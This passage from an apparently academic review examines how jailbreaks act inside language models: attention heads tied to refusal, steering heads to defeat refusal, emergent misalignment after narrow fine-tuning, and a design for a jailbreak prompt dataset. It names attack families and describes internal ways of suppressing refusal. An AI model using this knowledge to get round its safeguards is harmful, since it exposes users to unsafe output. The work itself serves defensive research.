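Head-level analysis asks which attention heads respond differently to a jailbreak. An early example is He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, who tested seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. They scored each head by how much its output directly favours a refusal token over a token of agreement:

$$\text{refusal score} = \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{Sorry}} - \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{Sure}}$$

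The vector **f** is the head's output, and each **w** is the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. He et al. scaled each head's activity to average 1, using harmful requests for the refusal head and harmless requests for the agreement head. These averages replace a matched prompt.

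| Prompts given to Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The figures in He et al. don't support their conclusion that every jailbreak method suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head almost exactly as active as it was on harmful requests, and AutoDAN barely changed the agreement head's activity. The methods seem to work in different ways, which an average over all seven would have hidden.

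The choice of tokens is another weak point. He et al. chose them using a direction learned from harmful and harmless prompts. This gave "Sorry" and "Sure" for Llama 2 7B but "Unfortunately" and "Title" for Vicuna 7B, and "Title" is an odd measure of agreement. The score also counts only a head's direct effect on the output, so it can overlook an early head that acts through later ones. The finding that the important heads are in late layers therefore partly reflects the method.

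### Suppressed heads and random heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for early attention heads by tracing the refusal direction backwards. They extracted this direction by difference-in-means at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and layer 14 of Llama 2 7B. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the activations it attends to, so they could calculate which direction in each earlier head's output would feed into the refusal direction.

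The study measured every head along its own direction on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of those same harmful requests. A head counted as affected if its values on refused requests and jailbreaks overlapped by less than half. In Llama 3, jailbreaks suppressed 21 heads, mostly in the first four layers, and strengthened 17, mostly in middle layers. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, only 7 heads count as suppressed, and with 0.6, 45 do.

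To test whether suppression could cause a jailbreak, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the suppressed heads away from refusal. They repeated this with equal numbers of random heads:

| Model | Suppressed heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 83.7% | 10.2% |

The percentages are attack success rates, which were close to zero without intervention. Altering about 20 heads therefore defeats refusal only if they are the right ones. But Yin and colleagues don't say whether the random control heads came from the same layers as the suppressed heads. Since most of the suppressed heads are in early layers, part of the gap could come from how strongly interventions there affect the rest of the model. They also caution that real jailbreaks may use other pathways.

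Yin and colleagues analyzed individual tokens and attributed nearly all of the difference between suppressed and strengthened heads to the text that the attack adds. The added tokens contributed a median of about −1.5 standard deviations to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones, while the tokens of the original request contributed about equally to both groups. The researchers had selected heads that moved in opposite directions, which guaranteed a difference but not which tokens would produce it.

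The same division would work for a many-shot prompt, where the shots and the final request are separate. A prompt written in cipher can't be divided this way, because every token belongs to both the request and its disguise. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the original request may never appear in full.

Yin and colleagues included many-shot jailbreaks, but their main results pool them with adversarial suffixes and other attacks. Only 176 of roughly 10,000 attack samples for Llama 3 met the requirement that the plain request fail and the attack succeed. An attack type that contributed few of those samples could work differently without changing the overall result.

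They conclude that models still represent harm during successful jailbreaks, partly because of the strengthened heads. Suppressing those heads reduced average activation in later layers by 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2, so most of the harm signal must come from other sources.

These results also can't establish where refusal happens in Llama 2 7B, because Yin and colleagues searched only its first 15 layers, while He and colleagues found their two main heads in layers 21 and 26. The studies may describe different stages of the same process.

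### Tracing towards a direction

A direction can replace the answer token as the measure of success. This helps when refusals don't start the same way, for example across languages. It also avoids LOCA's problem with answers that start with the same word.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then traced the change in each copy:

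1. Take 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. Average the activations over each answer's tokens, then average the differences between the two answers to get a direction.
2. Choose a layer where training has clearly moved the activation at the last prompt token towards that direction. They chose layer 23 and checked that adding the direction there increased misaligned answers.
3. Run the original model and the trained copy on the same prompt. Replace the output of one attention head in the original model with the output of the same head in the copy, at every prompt token.
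4. Measure how far this moves the original model's activation towards the direction, and repeat for all 368 heads in the earlier layers.

The score for head *H* is

$$R(H) = \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}}, \hat{\mathbf{v}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}, \hat{\mathbf{v}})$$

where **v̂** is the direction and each **h** is an activation at layer 23. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Patching each copy's top five heads together closed about 22% of the gap between the original and trained models for medical advice, 48% for finance and 52% for sports.

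Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the replacement during free generation, putting the original model's outputs into the five heads of each trained copy. As a control, they used ten sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
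| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is a better control than heads drawn from anywhere in the model, because it rules out the layer as the explanation. The medical result also shows why the control is needed, since random heads accounted for 5.4 points of the 16-point drop. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so it gives little evidence of how widely the result applies.

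Researchers could run one Crescendo conversation or many-shot prompt through two related models, only one of which refuses it. Both models receive the same prompt, so the tokens match however long it is. Researchers could then trace which attention heads account for the difference between the models along a refusal direction. This would explain why only one model resists the jailbreak, but it would not directly show what the jailbreak changes within either model.

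The direction still depends on the answers used to build it. All 50 pairs came from the medical copy, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may include differences in style or content. Cosine similarity can also mislead. If the direction is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6. Setting the second number to zero raises the similarity to 1, although the activation's projection onto the direction is still 3. Reporting the projection would reveal this.

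### Different baselines, different answers

Suppose an attention head adds 6 to the refusal direction during a jailbreak. The same head adds 5 on average for harmless requests and 9 for the refused request. These invented numbers give three results:

| Baseline | Effect of the head | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 − 0 = 6 | The head supports refusal |
| Average harmless request | 6 − 5 = 1 | The head hardly responds to harm |
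| Refused request | 6 − 9 = −3 | The jailbreak weakened the head |

The subtractions are all correct, but the second conclusion is false because the head adds 4 more for the refused request than for harmless ones. Only the last comparison measures what the jailbreak changed. Tracing a single run can locate a mechanism that contributes to the answer, but a researcher who claims that the jailbreak altered that mechanism also needs measurements from refused requests. These can be averages over prompts of any length.

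Each method needs its own check that the baseline isn't producing the result:

| Method | Hidden baseline | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Features set to zero in a replacement model | Intervene in the original model and report how much influence passes through error nodes |
| Dominance score | The rest of the same prompt | Score harmless turns or shots with the same lengths and positions |
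| Head-level analysis | Chosen answer tokens or a refusal direction, and average activity on reference prompts | Repeat with other tokens or directions, new reference prompts and random heads from the same layers |
| Direction-based tracing | The contrast set behind the direction, and a second model or a deleted component | Rebuild the direction from new examples and see whether the same heads rank highest |

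## Can one prompt set cover all of these jailbreaks?

A researcher can turn one list of harmful requests into a single dataset of conversations, many-shot prompts, ciphers and translations. Averaging results across these jailbreaks makes sense only if they all change the same thing inside the model. Three studies compare types of jailbreak directly, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

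### A correction that works across jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) studied 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests in four models. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between activations on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. Subtracting one type's vector while the model responded to prompts using another type made the second type less successful.

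In the conference version, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) report that this works even between jailbreaks with very different content, and suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. They also find that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced how harmful the model represented the prompt to be, which is evidence for what that mechanism could be.

Ball and colleagues used random vectors as a control, which makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a general push towards refusal. If subtracting a jailbreak vector acts like adding the refusal direction, it would stop almost any jailbreak, however it worked. Subtracting the vectors while the model responds to harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats would test this.

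The study covers little of the four families. It leaves out multi-turn jailbreaks, Base64 and ROT13. It includes requests in Italian but doesn't use them to test transfer between jailbreak types. The researchers also note that many-shot jailbreaks may work differently.

### Probes that fail on a new attack

Kirch and colleagues tested whether probes trained on some jailbreaks transfer to others. The probes used the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They were trained on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested on the tenth, with each attack left out in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%, and only a small portion of the probes exceeded 80%. Transfer was consistently better in one Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

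They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that there could be a universal feature their probes can't detect. Their dataset includes leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking characters) and short runs of example dialogues, so it comes closer to ciphers and many-shot prompts than Ball and colleagues' transfer test does. But the dataset has no conversations built on the tested model's own replies.

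Poor transfer could also have a simpler cause, which is that the probe learned to recognise the attack. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts with attack A succeed, but only 10 of 100 with attack B. Successes and failures are balanced overall, yet a probe that only recognises attack A would predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time. It would have learned nothing about why jailbreaks succeed, and it would be useless on attack C. Balancing successes and failures within each attack would remove this shortcut. Kirch and colleagues balanced their datasets but don't describe doing so within each attack.

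### Why both results can be true

A correction can transfer between two jailbreaks that work in different ways. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 5, and this signal equals the harm signal minus any suppression:

| Prompt | Harm signal | Suppression | Refusal signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8 | 0 | 8 | refusal |
| Jailbreak A | 3 | 0 | 3 | answer |
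| Jailbreak B | 8 | 5 | 3 | answer |

Jailbreak A makes the request look less harmful, while jailbreak B blocks the refusal without changing the harm signal. Both lower the refusal signal by 5. In a late layer, the vector for A includes that drop, so subtracting the vector also restores the refusal under B. But a probe trained on A that uses a low harm signal to predict success would wrongly predict that B fails.

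Ball and colleagues' correction could act on a late stage that many jailbreaks share, while Kirch and colleagues' probes pick up earlier steps that differ. A researcher has to measure harm and refusal separately to tell the late stage from the earlier steps.

### Measuring harm and refusal separately

Zhao and colleagues do this by reading activations at two positions. They find that activations at the last token of the user's message mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Their evidence comes from prompts where refusal didn't match harmfulness. When the models answered harmful requests, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the models refused showed the opposite pattern.

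Their harm score compares the activation **h** at the last token of the message with the average activations of harmful and harmless requests, **μ**, over all *L* layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(\mathbf{h}^{l}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(\mathbf{h}^{l}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

If the two similarities average 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.2. A positive score means the activation is closer to the harmful average.

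The difference between the averages gives a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. Adding it to harmless requests in Llama 3 8B produced refusals up to 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction produced them up to 100% of the time. Counting refusals therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions.

Zhao and colleagues solved this by adding a question to the prompt about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A stronger harm signal should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction moved answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good causal evidence that the two directions have different effects, at least in the three models tested.

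They then measured jailbreaks that had succeeded. The table shows the share that still had a positive harm score:

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Adversarial suffixes almost always left the harm signal in place, like jailbreak B in the invented example. Persuasion often behaved more like jailbreak A. Templates behaved differently across models, so even one type of jailbreak may not have a single mechanism. Averaging the three types in Llama 2 would give 80.5%, which doesn't describe any of them.

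These percentages need a comparison with harmless requests in the same templates, which the main results don't include. A template that talks a lot about breaking rules might score as harmful even when the request is for a soup recipe. The cutoff of 0 is also a convention, and Zhao and colleagues say the best value may be different. Persuasive rewording poses another problem because it changes the request itself. If the new version asks for something milder, a lower harm score is accurate and doesn't show that the jailbreak deceived the model.

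Zhao and colleagues also question how other studies interpret the last template token. Jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests there simply because the model is about to answer both. This challenges part of Ball and colleagues' explanation. It also applies to the many-shot drift measured by Chen and colleagues, who read the activation at the last token. Its movement to the harmless side could reflect weaker refusal rather than a lower estimate of harm. Also reading the activation at the last token of the final request would help distinguish these two explanations.

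The final token position is harder to use in other jailbreak families. The last message of a Crescendo conversation may be harmless on its own, so its final token may carry little information about the harmful aim. In a cipher prompt, the final token may be part of a fragment that the model hasn't yet decoded.

None of the three types that Zhao and colleagues tested belongs to the four families. Together, the three studies make it plausible that jailbreaks all weaken refusal but do so in different ways. They don't establish how each family does it. A shared prompt set could help answer that question, as long as it doesn't pool the families from the start, which would assume that they all work the same way.

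### What happens when only successful jailbreaks remain

Researchers often keep only the requests that a model refuses in plain form but answers under a jailbreak. This makes sense for patching, because a patch can restore a refusal only where the jailbreak has removed it, though it also changes the mix of requests in the set.

Suppose the four families succeed on 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of requests. If each success is independent of the others, the share of requests that succeed under all four is

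$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.0048$$

Fewer than one request in 100 would be left, and a list of 300 would shrink to one or two.

Successes are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Here are the same overall rates for 1,000 invented requests, half of them borderline and half severe:

| Family | Success on borderline requests | Success on severe requests | Overall |
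|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Many-shot | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Language switch | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| Cipher | 19% | 1% | 10% |

If successes are independent within each half, about 23 borderline requests succeed under all four jailbreak families, and almost certainly no severe requests do. The researcher has more requests than before but can no longer learn anything about severe ones.

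Filtering each family separately keeps more requests but makes the families hard to compare. The multi-turn set would contain 450 borderline and 150 severe requests, making it 75% borderline, while the cipher set would be 95% borderline. Suppose borderline requests average 4 on the harmfulness direction, severe ones average 8, and neither jailbreak changes these values. The average is 6 before filtering, 5 in the multi-turn set and 4.2 in the cipher set. Both jailbreaks would seem to hide harm, the cipher more than the multi-turn jailbreak.

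Comparing each jailbreak with its own plain request removes this error, since each difference would be 0. The result still applies only to the remaining requests.

In Kumar and Ahuja's evaluation of LOCA, this filtering removed between about 80% and 90% of the roughly 2,160 test prompts, leaving 222 to 438, depending on the model.

Kirch and colleagues' success rates for Llama 3.1 8B roughly show how unevenly the remaining pairs cover the attack styles. A test set of that size contains about 60 prompts per style. The median style succeeded 4% of the time, so it would contribute two or three pairs, while the most successful style, at 40%, could contribute about 24. LOCA's average of about six patches in Llama therefore gives the most weight to the styles that work best on that model. Reporting the number of patches and pairs for each style would show whether the average holds across styles.

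Filtering requests by the jailbreak's outcome introduces bias. Keeping only requests that the model refuses when asked plainly is less of a problem, because this removes the same requests from every jailbreak family.

### What failed attempts add

A dataset needs failed jailbreak attempts as well as successful ones to show whether a change in activations is related to success. Suppose a request's projection onto the refusal direction falls from 8 to 5 when a jailbreak succeeds. If it also falls to 5 when the same jailbreak fails, the drop probably comes from the prompt's format or is too small to determine the outcome. If it stays at 8 in failed attempts, the drop is more likely to be the cause of the success.

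Kirch and colleagues could train probes to predict jailbreak success only because they kept the failed prompts. But their judge counts an answer as a success only if it carries out the harmful request, and vague or incoherent text doesn't qualify. A leetspeak prompt could fail because the model refused or because it misread the request, so failures need a comprehension check too.

A jailbreak's successes and failures can still involve different requests. The strongest comparison uses several versions of one jailbreak on the same request, such as different sets of shots, where some versions succeed and others fail. But the versions also differ in wording, so testing what causes the difference in outcome requires patching between them.

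### The harmless group can reverse a finding

Harmless prompts also shape the result. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of harmful prompts in how a model's uncertainty changes from token to token. They converted activations from a middle layer directly into probabilities for the next token and calculated the entropy at each position *t*:

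$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. Their best score for Llama and Qwen was the share of steps at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down in Llama and Qwen and up in Gemma. If entropy goes from 5 to 4, then to 4.5 and then to 3, it falls in two of the three steps, so the score is 0.67.

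The researchers compared three collections of harmful requests with different harmless prompts. The table gives the mean AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Two main harmless collections | Harmless prompts close to the safety boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The prompts near the boundary, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, resemble harmful ones in topic and wording. Both columns use the same models, measure and harmful collections, so the drop comes from the choice of harmless prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score tracks a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness.

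They attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would lower the AUC only to about 0.5. On Llama, with one of the harmful collections, the AUC was 0.090, meaning that a harmless prompt scored as more "harmful" than a harmful one about 91% of the time. The groups still differed strongly, but in the opposite direction, perhaps because of length or style. The researchers leave a comparison with simple measures of length and topic to future work.

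The experiment provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests. The harmful prompts were plain benchmark requests, and the researchers didn't check whether any model answered them. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, without the chat training that normally teaches a model to refuse. But the warning about harmless groups applies to any contrast set.

Prompts near the boundary aren't necessarily better. Another "harmless" example in that collection requests an email that asks a user for login credentials, and a model could reasonably treat this as harmful. People should review such labels, or a disagreement about the label will look like a failure of the probe.

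The conclusion also depends on which harmless prompts are used for comparison. If a measure separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones, the difference may reflect topic or style. If it separates them from harmless prompts near the boundary, that is better evidence that it tracks harm. A harmless twin, which keeps a harmful request's structure but changes its aim, also makes the four-cell comparison possible.

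### Building the combined set

These points lead to a design that covers all four families without assuming that they share a mechanism. It starts with one list of harmful requests that the model refuses in plain English. Each request gets a harmless twin of about the same length and difficulty. Every family then needs three prompts per request:

| Family | Jailbreak | Harmless twin | Length control |
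|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | Conversation that leads to the harmful request | Similar conversation that leads to the twin | Unrelated conversation with as many turns and tokens, then the direct request |
| Many-shot | Shots, then the harmful request | The same shots, then the twin | Neutral text of equal length, then the harmful request |
| Cipher | Harmful request in cipher | Twin in the same cipher | Plain request, reworded to the same token count |
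| Language switch | Translated harmful request | Translated twin | Plain request, reworded to the same token count |

Including the two plain versions, each request needs 2 + 4 × 3 = 14 prompts, so a list of 200 requests needs 2,800. Many-shot prompts also need controls for the content and number of shots. The researcher can check comprehension from the answers to the harmless twins, and should apply the same standard in every family.

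A researcher can use the same conversations for every model by scripting the model's replies. They should also run a sample of the conversations with each model's own replies, to check that the script doesn't change the result.

The researcher should measure harm and refusal separately. For prompts with a clear final request, harm could be measured at the last token of that request and refusal at the last template token. When the request is spread over a conversation, fixed answer tokens provide another position shared by all the prompts. The researcher should also generate full answers and keep every attempt, including failed ones.

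For request *i* in family *f*, the main comparison is

$$d_{i,f} = (J_{i,f} - P_i) - (J'_{i,f} - P'_i)$$

*J* is the measurement on the jailbreak and *P* the one on the plain request, while *J′* and *P′* are the same measurements for the harmless twin. Together they apply the four-cell design to one request at a time. Averaging *d* over the requests gives one result per family. If two families show a drop of 4 and the other two show none, the average drop of 2 is wrong for all four, so the separate results have to come first.

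### Counting requests, not prompts

Four jailbreaks of one request are not four independent pieces of evidence. If the request is unusually easy, it may succeed in every family. With *n* results, *m* results per request and an average correlation *ρ* between results for the same request, the effective sample size for an overall average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Running the same 200 requests in each of four jailbreak families gives 800 results. If results from the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 carry as much information as 800 / 2.5 = 320 independent results. Treating all 800 as independent would make the standard error about 1.6 times too small.

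A bootstrap grouped by request avoids this error. The researcher draws 200 requests at random from the list, with replacement, takes all versions of each and recalculates the results, then repeats this many times. Sharing requests across families also helps when comparing them, because differences in difficulty partly cancel. Kirch and colleagues calculated their error bars from the number of prompts. This is reasonable for a single missing attack, where each request appears once, but would overstate the precision of a result pooled over many attacks.

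### Leaving out one family

To test for a shared mechanism, a researcher could train a probe on three families and test it on the fourth. The test should also use new requests, because the probe might otherwise succeed by memorizing which requests are easy. For example, the researcher could train the probe on 150 requests in three families and test it on the other 50 in the fourth.

Two further tests make the result easier to interpret. The first runs the same probe on the 50 new requests in the three families it was trained on. If it does well there but poorly on the family left out of training, the signal doesn't transfer. The second trains another probe on the left-out family. If that probe fails too, the activations at this position may hold little information about success in that family, and poor transfer wouldn't be evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

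Good transfer would only show a correlation, so the researcher would then have to patch or subtract the shared direction in the held-out family and check that the model still answers the harmless twins. Each family should also contain several different attacks, because one Crescendo script or one cipher can't represent its whole family.

Published studies have used most of these parts, but separately:

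| Part of the design | Published use | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Shared requests | Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues, across many attacks | One list can serve all four families |
| Harmless twins | Ifebi and colleagues, in 18 languages | Twins will work equally well in conversations and many-shot prompts |
| Length controls | Arditi and colleagues for suffixes, Kim and colleagues for many-shot prompts | Comparable controls are possible for conversations and ciphers |
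| Comprehension check | Zhu and colleagues for ciphers, Fu and colleagues for long texts | One standard can apply to every family |
| Failed attempts kept | Kirch and colleagues | Separating refusals from misunderstandings will clarify the mechanism |
| Harm and refusal measured separately | Zhao and colleagues, for three other types of jailbreak | The same positions will work in the four families |
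| Uncertainty grouped by request | Standard practice for repeated measurements | The correlation is large enough to matter for jailbreaks |
| One group left out | Kirch and colleagues, with single attacks | Leaving out a whole family and using new requests will reveal shared mechanisms |
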